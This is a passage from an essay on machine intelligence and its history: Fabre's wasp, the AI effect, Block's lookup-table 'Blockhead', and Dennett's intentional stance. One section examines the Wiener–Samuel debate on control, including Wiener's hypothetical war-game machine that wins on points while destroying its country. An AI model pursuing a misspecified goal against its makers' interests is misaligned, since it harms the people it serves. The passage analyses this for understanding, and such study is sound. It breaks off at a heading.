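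Moving the wasp's cricket, like typing "I am not unhappy" to ELIZA, prompts a mistake that suggests the behavior follows a fixed rule. A wasp that knew why it was checking its burrow would presumably not need to check it forty times. But anyone can read ELIZA's rules and predict mistakes from them. Nobody had a list of the wasp's rules, so the people who told the story inferred a mechanism from the mistake. If many wasps do not make that mistake, there is little reason to believe in the mechanism.

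The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the experiment in 1879. He believed that God had created each species along with its behaviour, and he took the wasp's persistence as a sign of instinct rather than reason. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines in a computer's memory. Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's version in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett referred to the wasp repeatedly over thirty years, and in 1984 he considered whether humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

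Hofstadter thought that people differ from the wasp in having something like a "loop detector", which alerts them when they are repeating themselves. Feser (2013), a philosopher who holds that our power to form concepts is not physical, quotes him as writing that the ability to break out of loops of all sorts "seems the antithesis of the mechanical". Hofstadter meant noticing patterns that neither evolution nor schooling had prepared someone for. Avoiding one particular kind of repetition is much easier to mechanise. ELIZA records the last reply it used for each pattern and moves on to the next, so it is less repetitive than Fabre's wasp without understanding anything.

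### Wasps that broke the loop

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre had also visited another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with a different species of *Sphex*. They tested one wasp on three days, and each day she stopped making the extra inspections after they had moved her prey four to seven times.

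Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 work of popular science by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The paragraph that describes Fabre's forty repetitions also says that the Peckhams' wasp was "not quite so automatic", but Wooldridge left this out. He also omitted Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check for his readers, few of whom knew much about insects. Later writers generalized the claim, and one wrote in 2003 that every *Sphex* wasp could be tricked in this way.

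In a more systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places around the entrance. Twelve went back inside to inspect the burrow all 15 times. Ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So some wasps are as persistent as the wasp in the story, but a large minority are not.

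Even the repeated visits to the burrow may serve a purpose. Walter Teschner, who studied a related genus in the 1950s, observed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they cannot skip it. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. An observer who knows only that the burrow was empty a minute ago may therefore be wrong to think that the wasp doesn't need to go back in.

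Breaking the loop does not show that a wasp understands its situation, since a programmer could produce the same behaviour with a rule to stop inspecting after five visits. The Peckhams' results refute the claim that the wasp is stuck in an endless loop, but they are compatible with many other mechanisms. Teschner saw behaviour that is harder to explain with a counting rule. One wasp had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned.

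Evidence also suggests that a wasp can use what she learns from an inspection later. In the 1930s and early 1940s, Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in the nests of another digger wasp. After inspecting a nest, the mother adjusted how much food she brought, and the effect could last into the next day. More recently, researchers from the University of Exeter and the University of Cambridge found that digger wasps on a heath in Surrey could remember up to nine nests and fed their young in order of age, though they sometimes made mistakes. The BBC's *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory* reported that experts did not yet know how the wasps did it. Any explanation will have to account for these abilities as well as the forty repetitions.

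Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why people kept repeating the story. The first is that it suits both people who think human minds are not physical, because it separates insects from us, and materialists, because it suggests that our own behaviour is mechanical too. The second draws on a study in which people stopped seeing moving objects as alive once they could control them. The wasp may likewise stop seeming like an agent when an experimenter can make her start again at will. Both hypotheses are plausible, but Keijzer did not test them. Two philosophers who used the story in 2007 knew the evidence was in doubt, but wrote in a footnote that the general idea was clear enough. NC State University's *Case Study*, a page for students, still presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

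### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it and people understand the method. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in AI research, in which people stop counting a problem as a demonstration of intelligence once it has been solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler reportedly said that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but people now tend to think of them as ordinary engineering.

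Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had described this psychology by 1962. In an article that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum reports Minsky's suggestion that a process seems intelligent to observers who cannot see how it gets its results. When they begin to understand it, they often feel a little fooled and call it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum added jokingly that programs so complex or badly documented that even their authors lose track of them obviously have the highest IQs. This is absurd because losing the documentation does not make a program more intelligent. By the same reasoning, finding the documentation should not make it less intelligent.

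But people are sometimes right to stop calling a program intelligent. Suppose they believe that only an intelligent being could do a certain task, and then someone writes a program that does it but fails at almost everything else. It is often more reasonable to conclude that the task needs less intelligence than they thought, rather than that the program is intelligent. Chess is a common example, since people once expected that playing it well would require general intelligence. Taking dictation is another. A program can transcribe a lecture on tax law without being able to answer questions about tax, so transcription doesn't require following the argument. ELIZA similarly showed that a machine could play a therapist for a few minutes without knowing what any of the words meant.

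In each of these cases, people learned something about the task from what the program could not do. Critics who complain of moving goalposts are right only when people stop calling a program intelligent for some other reason, such as learning how it works. If a machine ever has general intelligence, it will work by some method, and people may come to understand that method too. Anyone who defines intelligence by Tesler's remark would have to deny that the machine was intelligent as soon as it existed, whatever it could do.

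## A lookup table that converses like a person

ELIZA's rules counted against its intelligence because a reader could predict bad replies from them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that gives only good replies, and argued that the way it works still shows that it is not intelligent. If he is right, explaining how a machine works can show that it is not intelligent even when nothing is wrong with its behaviour.

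Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacks a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. ELIZA had shown how easily a program could fool people, so Block considered a stricter definition that did not depend on a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

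### A reply for every conversation

Block's machine needs a very large team of programmers, who do the following:

1. They list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and nobody types infinitely fast.
2. They keep each series that reads as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would.
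3. They record these conversations on tape and add a simple search program. When the judge types a sentence, the program finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, it finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

Because the program matches the whole conversation, the machine can seem to learn. A judge could explain that "flumpish" means tired from swimming, then ask half an hour later whether Aunt Bertha is ever flumpish. The tape contains a sensible answer because the programmers foresaw that conversation too. The programmers also have to get the timing right. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203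 than to add 347 and 702. The machine must therefore store a time for printing each character.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who discovers his method will rightly stop admiring his chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people call the machine Blockhead and often present it as a decisive objection to the test.

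This argument denies intelligence only to one very narrow kind of mechanism, which finds a recording that matches the conversation so far and prints the next sentence. Block did not think that all programs were unintelligent. He imagined meeting Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked quite differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He thought the machine lacked "richness" of information processing, which perhaps has to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he could not say much more about it. His account of intelligence is therefore incomplete, but his objection to the definition he was attacking still holds. As he pointed out, we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

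Block's machine is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Their formula doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so the table gets the same score as a person who would act identically in every environment. Anyone who keeps their definition has to accept that the table would be as intelligent as the person.

### The size of the table

Modern language programs divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that there are 50,000 possible tokens and that the table needs an entry for every input of exactly 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph. There are 50,000 choices for the first token, 50,000 for the second, and so on, so the number of entries is:

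50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^390 entries. Most of these inputs are gibberish, and leaving them out would make the table much smaller, but covering an hour's conversation instead of a paragraph would make it much larger. Block's rough guess was that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour-long test would need about 100 sentences. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations.

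Any machine that people could actually build would therefore have to work out its replies from something far smaller. Addition is a simple example of how this is possible. A table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would have about 10^40 entries. A child who adds column by column needs to know only what to do with two digits and a possible carry. There are 200 such cases, and the child uses them over and over again. This works because all the sums follow the same pattern. A compact program that conversed sensibly about almost anything would likewise have to use the same stored material in a huge number of conversations, so that material would have to capture something that the conversations had in common. (For the same reason, a language model that fits on real computers cannot be a lookup table of Block's kind.)

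Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argued that to explain how the program could be so compact, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this reply extremely interesting. But he is reluctant to take a position on its implication that a compact program would be sentient while a huge table with the same replies would not.

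Compactness is not enough for intelligence, since the rule for adding columns of numbers is very compact and nobody thinks it is intelligent. ELIZA was also small, and it replied to every input, though often badly. The critics' inference is plausible only for a compact program that also replies sensibly across a very wide range of subjects. Even then, the size calculation proves only that the program exploits patterns in conversation. We would need further evidence to tell whether it does so by anything like reasoning.

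Aaronson used the table to answer people who think no computer could converse like a person. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, had argued that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Aaronson replied that a table for conversations of limited length is finite, so some program could always produce the right replies. Someone who thinks computers will never pass the test therefore has to argue that every such program would need an impossible amount of time or memory. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this.

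### Who did the thinking

A natural reply to Block is that the conversation shows the intelligence of the people who filled the table. Block agreed. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the tape.

He also considered the objection that we could then credit the programmers with the intelligence of any machine they built. He answered that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, they would not have thought of its puns themselves. Its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

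In a footnote, Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident. Nobody would then have thought of the replies, so its lack of intelligence must come from its very simple processing. The chess example gives less support to this claim, because we stop admiring Jones when we learn that the grandmasters chose his moves, and nobody chose the accidental machine's replies.

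McDermott suggested that the table might instead come from a computer model of a human mind. He argued that we can't rule out such a model, and that a programmer who had one could use automatic rules to turn it into a table. Programmers already speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. The table could then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". McDermott concluded that we can't rule out that the table is intelligent.

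His argument shows that a table could contain the results of a lot of thinking, but it is less clear that any thinking happens when the machine looks up a reply. A student who works out the answers to a leaked exam and copies them from a card the next day did the thinking before the exam. McDermott would say that we should compare the person with the whole table, not with the small program that searches it. But the machine may read only a tiny fraction of the table in any one conversation, and he would have to explain how the rest contributes to the machine's intelligence.

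### A machine that nobody could build

The table's size is also a reason to distrust our intuitions about it. We think of looking things up as mindless because we have used dictionaries and phone books, which can't hold a conversation, but nobody has experience with a table larger than the universe.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so it has to hold in every case we can describe without contradiction. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, a married lighthouse keeper who lives alone would refute the definition, even if no such man had ever existed. Likewise, if the table would lack intelligence, it refutes the definition of intelligence.

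This answer works against defining thinking as passing the Turing test, but it does not show that the test is poor evidence of intelligence. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing was not defining thinking. He needed to claim only that any machine that does well in the test in the actual world thinks, and a table that cannot exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

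The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block had refuted the definition, but in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he worked out how long a judge would have to talk to a machine to rule out stored replies. He estimated that English carries about five bits of information per word, or about 17 bits per second at a normal speaking rate. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even if the universe could store 10^200 bits, a very generous estimate, the table would be too big to fit after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

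His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also took account of the time signals need to travel, since a machine the size of the universe could not fetch most of its entries before the conversation ended. This lowered the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

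A smaller table could still pass by luck if the judge happened to choose conversations it covered, so Shieber proposed repeating the test. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of 100 conversations chosen at random is less than 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is less than 1 in 10^27. Real judges do not choose questions at random, but they can follow up on any reply that seems weak, which should make a table easier to catch.

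David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a requirement to the test that the program be reasonably small, so that it must compress what it knows about the world. Block had already considered a similar change to the definition and argued that anyone who makes it concedes his main point, because a limit on a machine's resources is a condition on what happens inside it. Shieber answered that, given what physics allows, a conversation can show whether a machine meets this condition. Shieber seems right, and his answer is compatible with Block's claim that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its replies.

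Shieber's calculations apply only to machines that rely entirely on memorised replies, so they don't rule out another machine Block had suggested, which combines a relatively small table with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought this machine might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble during a long test. But ELIZA's quick failures are a reason to doubt that its tricks would help much against an alert judge.

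### The same replies, the same harm

Block extended his argument from conversation to everything a person can do. He imagined Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Only a finite number of these pictures can arrive in a given time, so programmers could in principle build a table that lists a suitable action for every series of pictures. A robot with this table could act as intelligently as a person in every situation, but Block would say that it had no intelligence.

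Suppose a person operates the gates of a dam and would open them if a convincing forged order arrived. A lookup table that matched this person's behaviour exactly would open the same gates and flood the same houses. An engineer who learned that the operator was only a lookup table would have no reason to think the people downstream were safer. A difference between the table and a person would affect the flood only if it changed what happened at the gates.

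The same is true if the person wants to flood the valley and would try a second gate if the first one jammed. The table has an entry for the jammed gate, so it would also try the second gate and would therefore count as goal-directed. Someone could accept this and still agree with Block that the table has no intelligence.

False information can also do harm regardless of what produced it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) argues that the risks of taking a language model's output at face value do not depend on whether the model passes a Turing test. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview combined two men with the same name, describing Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. A reader who believed this would be just as wrong if it had come from a careless person or from Block's tape.

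Two real machines, however, can agree on every test so far and differ on the next input, and knowing how they work may help an engineer predict which one will open the gates. The mechanism also affects what people can do to prevent harm. Block's programmers chose every reply on the tape, so they could have left out any that would open the gates at the wrong time. A program that computes its replies can produce one that nobody has read, so its makers have to predict it from the mechanism or find it by testing.

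## The checkers program: Wiener and Samuel on danger in 1960

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to beat him at checkers. In the journal *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener took it as evidence that machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel replied there that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it except what people have put in. They broadly agreed about how the program worked but disagreed about whether that explanation gave people a reason to feel safe.

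### How the program chose a move

A program could in theory play perfect checkers by following every line of play to the end of the game. But Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of choices in a game at 10^40, far too many for any computer to go through. Samuel's program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It measured features that usually matter in checkers, such as who has more pieces and who has more freedom to move, then multiplied each measurement by a number called a weight and added up the results.

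A simplified version might use only two features. Let P be the program's lead in pieces and M its lead in available moves, or mobility. With a weight of 5 on pieces and 1 on mobility, the formula is:

score = 5P + 1M.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two possible replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | P | M | Score if mobility has weight 1 | Score if mobility has weight 3 |
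|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| A | second | −1 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| B | first | 0 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| B | second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 1 on mobility, the highest score in the table is the +2 that may follow move A. But the opponent can answer A by winning a piece, which leaves the program with −3. The lowest score that can follow B is 0, so the program plays B. This rule, called minimax, is to choose the move whose lowest possible score is highest, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score. When the program looks further ahead, it works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest score wherever it is the opponent's turn and the highest wherever it is its own.

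If we raise the weight on mobility to 3, the worst score after A becomes +1, while the worst after B is still 0. The program therefore plays A and lets its opponent win a piece in return for more freedom to move. Only the weight has changed, and the board position and the search are the same as before.

Samuel wrote the list of features himself, but the program adjusted the weights as it played. In one method he described in a 1959 paper, the program scored the current position directly with the formula, then again by looking ahead, and treated the second score as more reliable. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program put more weight on the features that had counted in its favour and less on those that had counted against it. It also stored positions with their scores. If a stored score came from looking three moves ahead, and the program met that position at the end of another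 three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead.

Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that a checkers program with fixed weights seems to have a rigid personality, because a trick that beats it once will always beat it. ELIZA was rigid in this way. If the weights change with experience, the trick may stop working, and last week's list of the program's mistakes may be out of date.

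Knowing the method still helped people find weaknesses. Wiener reported that learning programs for checkers were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, which he attributed to their using the same strategy throughout the game. When few pieces are left, a player mostly needs to move into position rather than attack. This is a good use of a mechanistic description because it identifies a particular fault and suggests a remedy, learning separate weights for the endgame.

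### Wiener's warning

Wiener, who taught at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a view he attributed to the man in the street, that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain under the control of its makers, who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

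Wiener rejected the attitude entirely. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He conceded that perhaps we could sooner or later understand, element by element, the behaviour of any machine we can build. But we might understand it only long after the machine had finished its task. A driver whose car is heading for a wall may know how to stop it and still hit the wall before reacting.

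Wiener used Samuel's program as his example of a machine that did more than its maker foresaw. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, and so they escaped "completely effective control". In the later book he also argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, Samuel should have had no difficulty beating it, yet it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period.

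This argument works as long as the program makes mistakes, since a player who knew them all in advance could set traps. Samuel was not an expert player, and according to Wiener he started winning again after some instruction and practice. But by 1964, Burck reported, the program consistently beat him, and the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* records that it also won a game against a Connecticut state champion. Samuel clearly did not foresee everything his program would do, but it is much less clear that he had lost control of it in a way that matters for danger, because the program could only choose checkers moves and he could switch the computer off at any time.

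Wiener's bottle factory is better evidence for his conclusion. The owner programs an automatic factory for maximum productivity. It fills warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory ruins him without learning, outwitting anyone or resisting being switched off. He could have stopped it at any time during those six months, but he did not know that he needed to.

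Wiener compared this predicament to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease. A patient with the disease cannot stand up, even if his muscles work normally, because he can no longer sense what position he is in. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who lacks the information to decide when to press it.

The factory also shows why the saying that Wiener attacked offers little comfort. The owner put in an instruction to make as many bottles as possible, and that is what came out. The harm came from the difference between what he asked for and what he wanted. Wiener had made this point in 1949, in a draft for The New York Times that the newspaper did not print. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the draft's prediction that machines would do what we ask of them rather than what we ought to ask. In 1960 he advised anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt to make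 sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks from AI, cites this advice as an early statement of the problem of matching a machine's purpose to human preferences.

Wiener's most alarming example combined a badly chosen purpose with learning. A machine could not learn to direct a nuclear war by fighting real ones, so its programmers would have to train it on a war game with scoring rules. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might learn a policy that won on points but would destroy the country. The checkers program's scoring formula could misjudge who was winning, but the rules of checkers determined who had won.

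### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, "does not possess a will", and, apart from rare malfunctions, outputs nothing that people have not put in. He said its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set. He expected that programs would one day change their own rules and even design other machines, but insisted that someone would first have to instruct them how. He concluded that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

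This is an exclusion argument about danger. Samuel thought that a machine without a will of its own could not threaten us. He had some reason to think that Wiener was attributing a will to machines. Wiener had compared them to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and had written that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. The comparison is weak, because a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order, and nobody has shown that a checkers program does. However, Wiener's bottle factory example does not depend on the comparison with slaves.

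Someone can reject Samuel's conclusion without believing in magic. He was right that no extra ingredient enters the computer when it starts to win, but "put in" can mean two things. It can mean that the program and the data it receives determine every output, which is true of the checkers program and equally true of a program that wrecks a factory. It can also mean that the programmer had the output in mind, which is false of the checkers program. Samuel did not choose its final weights, which came partly from his rules and partly from the games it played. The same code could have ended up with different weights if it had played different opponents.

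His phrase "subsidiary intentions" raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that the war game awards points for destroying enemy bases and none for keeping one's own cities. A program that follows its instructions might derive the aim of leaving the cities undefended so that it can use their missiles elsewhere. Every step follows from rules the programmers wrote, but the aim would horrify them. The danger to people in the cities is the same whether we call the intention the programmers' or the machine's.

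The other half of the dilemma conflates the claim that human actions are mechanical with the claim that human will is an illusion. A person might accept the first and reject the second, just as physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules without concluding that nothing is hot. On this view, having a will consists in something like weighing reasons and acting on the result, which a mechanism could in principle do. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early AI researchers whom Burck interviewed for his article, held that a person was no more and no less determinate than a computer, with genes as the initial program. Presumably, this half of the dilemma would not have embarrassed them. Whether they were right about people depends on what brains do. Samuel did not argue that point, but simply found the mechanical view of human beings unbelievable.

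One can also accept everything Samuel says about the will and still think that machines are dangerous. He came close to this position himself. He granted that machines could outdo their designers and be dangerous, just as a car goes faster than its designer can run and causes accidents. He also accepted that machines modelled on networks of nerve cells would be unpredictable, and therefore potentially dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. He was not worried at the time, because the largest networks anyone could build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. Samuel inferred danger from unpredictability here without mentioning a will, as Wiener had done for learning machines.

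In 1964 Samuel was still reassuring. According to Burck, he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He added that if people did get closer, their control over the machine would grow along with their understanding of thought. This assumes that people must understand how a machine will think before they can build it. His own program is a counterexample on a small scale, because he understood how it learned without knowing what strategy it would learn. Engineers have since trained very large neural networks without first working out what the connections should be.

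### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

The idea that a machine gives out only what people put in is much older than Samuel. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

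Alan Turing replied to her in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test. One form of her objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he often worked out too hastily what they would do and got it wrong. But he thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

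Checkers shows that that assumption can be wrong. A child can learn the rules in a few minutes, and those rules determine the result if both sides play perfectly. But nobody knew the result until 2007, when a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that it is a draw. Their computers had been working on the problem, on and off, since 1989.

Turing's surprises do not show that a machine is intelligent. Dice also surprise people, and Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind rather than from the machine. Lovelace's defenders can also say that a surprising result was in the instructions all along. But then a harmful result can also be in the instructions without anyone having noticed it, so we cannot use her principle that a machine only follows instructions to conclude that it is safe.

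Her phrase "know how to order" also needs careful reading once machines learn. Samuel told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seemed to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than doing the intelligent thing oneself. He knew how to order a computer to improve at checkers, but he did not know how to play as well as the resulting program. Turing had also foreseen that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour.

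### Describing, predicting and intervening

Wiener and Samuel talked past each other partly because "understanding a machine" can mean knowing its rules, knowing what it will do next, or knowing enough to stop it in time. With ELIZA, knowing the rules is nearly enough to know what it will do next, because a person with the script and a pencil can work out the next reply in a minute or so.

To predict the checkers program's next move, the same person would need the current weights as well as the code, and a lot of time. Suppose that each side has eight legal moves at every turn and the program looks ahead three moves for each side. It then has 8^6 = 262,144 final positions to score. Someone who scored one position a minute without sleeping would need about 182 days to predict a single move. The description is complete and the prediction is possible, but the game would end long before the person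 finished the calculation.

A second computer could do the work much faster. If an engineer gives an exact copy of the program the same position and weights, it will choose the same move, so she can try the copy first and see what happens. Machines have this advantage over people, and Wiener said little about it. But the test covers only the inputs she thinks to try. If the original keeps learning from new opponents, testing a copy today cannot show what the original's weights will be next month.

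Some useful predictions don't require working out the details. Since Samuel's program considered only legal moves, anyone who had checked that part of the code could be confident that it would never move a piece backwards before the piece became a king, whatever weights it learned. An engineer who knows that a controller's only output is a valve setting between 0 and 50% can rule out a fully open valve, as long as the hardware works. In such cases the mechanistic description supports a claim of safety because it identifies a limit on what the machine can do, while the statement that the machine "only follows its program" identifies no such limit.

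Being able to intervene is different from being able to predict or explain what a machine does. Samuel could end the game at any moment, even though he could not predict his program's next move. The driver heading for the wall can predict the crash but can't prevent it. People can intervene only if they notice the problem, have a way to stop the machine, and have enough time to use it. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 built up in 45 minutes, and even a perfect explanation of the faulty code the next morning would not have recovered the money.

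Burck described a similar warning from 1964, in which David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler said that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally making the decisions would have no time to make them. Burck thought this one-sided, since it assumed that people would take the worst possible course, and he pointed out that experts were already studying the problem. He had a point, because a machine's owners can make it wait for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. But waiting can put them at a disadvantage, especially if a rival's machine does not wait, so we can't assume that they will add the delay.

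### Where the responsibility lies

Samuel's argument is strongest on blame. If the machine's purpose came from people, so did the decisions to give it that purpose, to connect it to a factory or a missile, and to leave it running. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained that people who shared Wiener's later views were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener himself had written in 1952 that the danger of machines was not that of an independent will, but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true, and that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation.

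He was right to resist the idea that a machine could take the blame. Johnson and Kobler feared that computers would encourage people to escape responsibility. A computer gives a neat, consistent judgement without hesitation, so its users may stop asking whether it left anything out. A manager who says "the computer decided" leaves out the people who chose what it would optimise and agreed to act on its answer.

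But this does not make the machine harmless. The bottle manufacturer is still bankrupt, even though he is responsible for his bankruptcy. People can also be responsible for a particular harm that nobody foresaw. A camper who lights a fire in a dry forest and goes to sleep cannot say which trees will burn, but we blame him because he started something he could not predict or put out. On Samuel's own view of machines, a programmer who releases a learning system without knowing what it will learn, or how to stop it, is in much the same position.

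## Chess programs and what it takes to pursue a goal

Samuel insisted that a machine has no will, but people who play chess against a computer often say that it wants to swap queens or is trying to trap a bishop. Thinking this way helps them guess its next move. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to work out what such talk means.

### Three ways to predict a move

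Suppose a knight attacks the program's queen, and the queen has only one safe square to move to. Dennett described three "stances", or ways of predicting what the program will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from the state of its hardware and the laws of physics. In principle this always works, but it would require tracking billions of transistors, so people use it mainly to explain faults such as overheating. The design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, so an observer can predict its output by reading the program. The intentional stance is much quicker. The observer treats the program as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and predicts, without seeing the code, that the queen will go to the safe square. She would predict the same of a human opponent.

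She may be wrong if the program has a bug that she would have found by reading its code. But if such predictions usually succeed, Dennett counts the program as an intentional system. *The Intentional Stance*, a page of Lancaster University course notes, explains that whether the system "really" has beliefs and desires is not the issue for him.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that the intentional stance also picks out something real. Someone could describe a string of a thousand alternating 0s and 1s as "01, five hundred times", which is much shorter than the string. For a typical string of coin tosses, no description is much shorter than the full list. Dennett held that a pattern exists wherever a shorter description is possible, whether or not anyone has found it. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) describes these patterns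 as regularities that exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compression.

One of Dennett's examples was the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A big enough arrangement of squares can work as a computer, so it could play chess. An observer could calculate every square at every step using only the rule. If she realised that the grid was playing chess, she could also predict much of what it would do by looking for good moves. These predictions would be less certain and less detailed, but they would take far less work.

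The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of aliens who could calculate every physical event and would never need to think about goals. Dennett's reply, recounted in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, is a good answer to the argument that this makes talk of goals unnecessary. He said the aliens would still miss something real. A chess program could announce its queen move on a screen, on paper or with a robot arm. The aliens would predict the light, the ink and the motion of the arm, but they might not notice that these were all the same move, or that the program would have found another way to save the queen if the safe square had been different.

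The usual objection is that a useful way of predicting things need not be true. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists. Dennett once called his account "instrumentalism", a word for treating a theory only as a tool. But Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett later considered the word "a tactical error", because he had always been a sort of realist about beliefs and desires.

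The objection shows that successful predictions are not enough to prove that a program has a goal in every sense of the word. If having a goal requires consciousness, for example, a record of chess moves can't show whether the program has one. But successful predictions are good evidence that it has a goal in the ordinary sense, provided they cover situations in which reaching the same outcome requires different actions. The star sphere fails a comparable test because it would mislead a traveller who flew to another star.

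### Deep Blue

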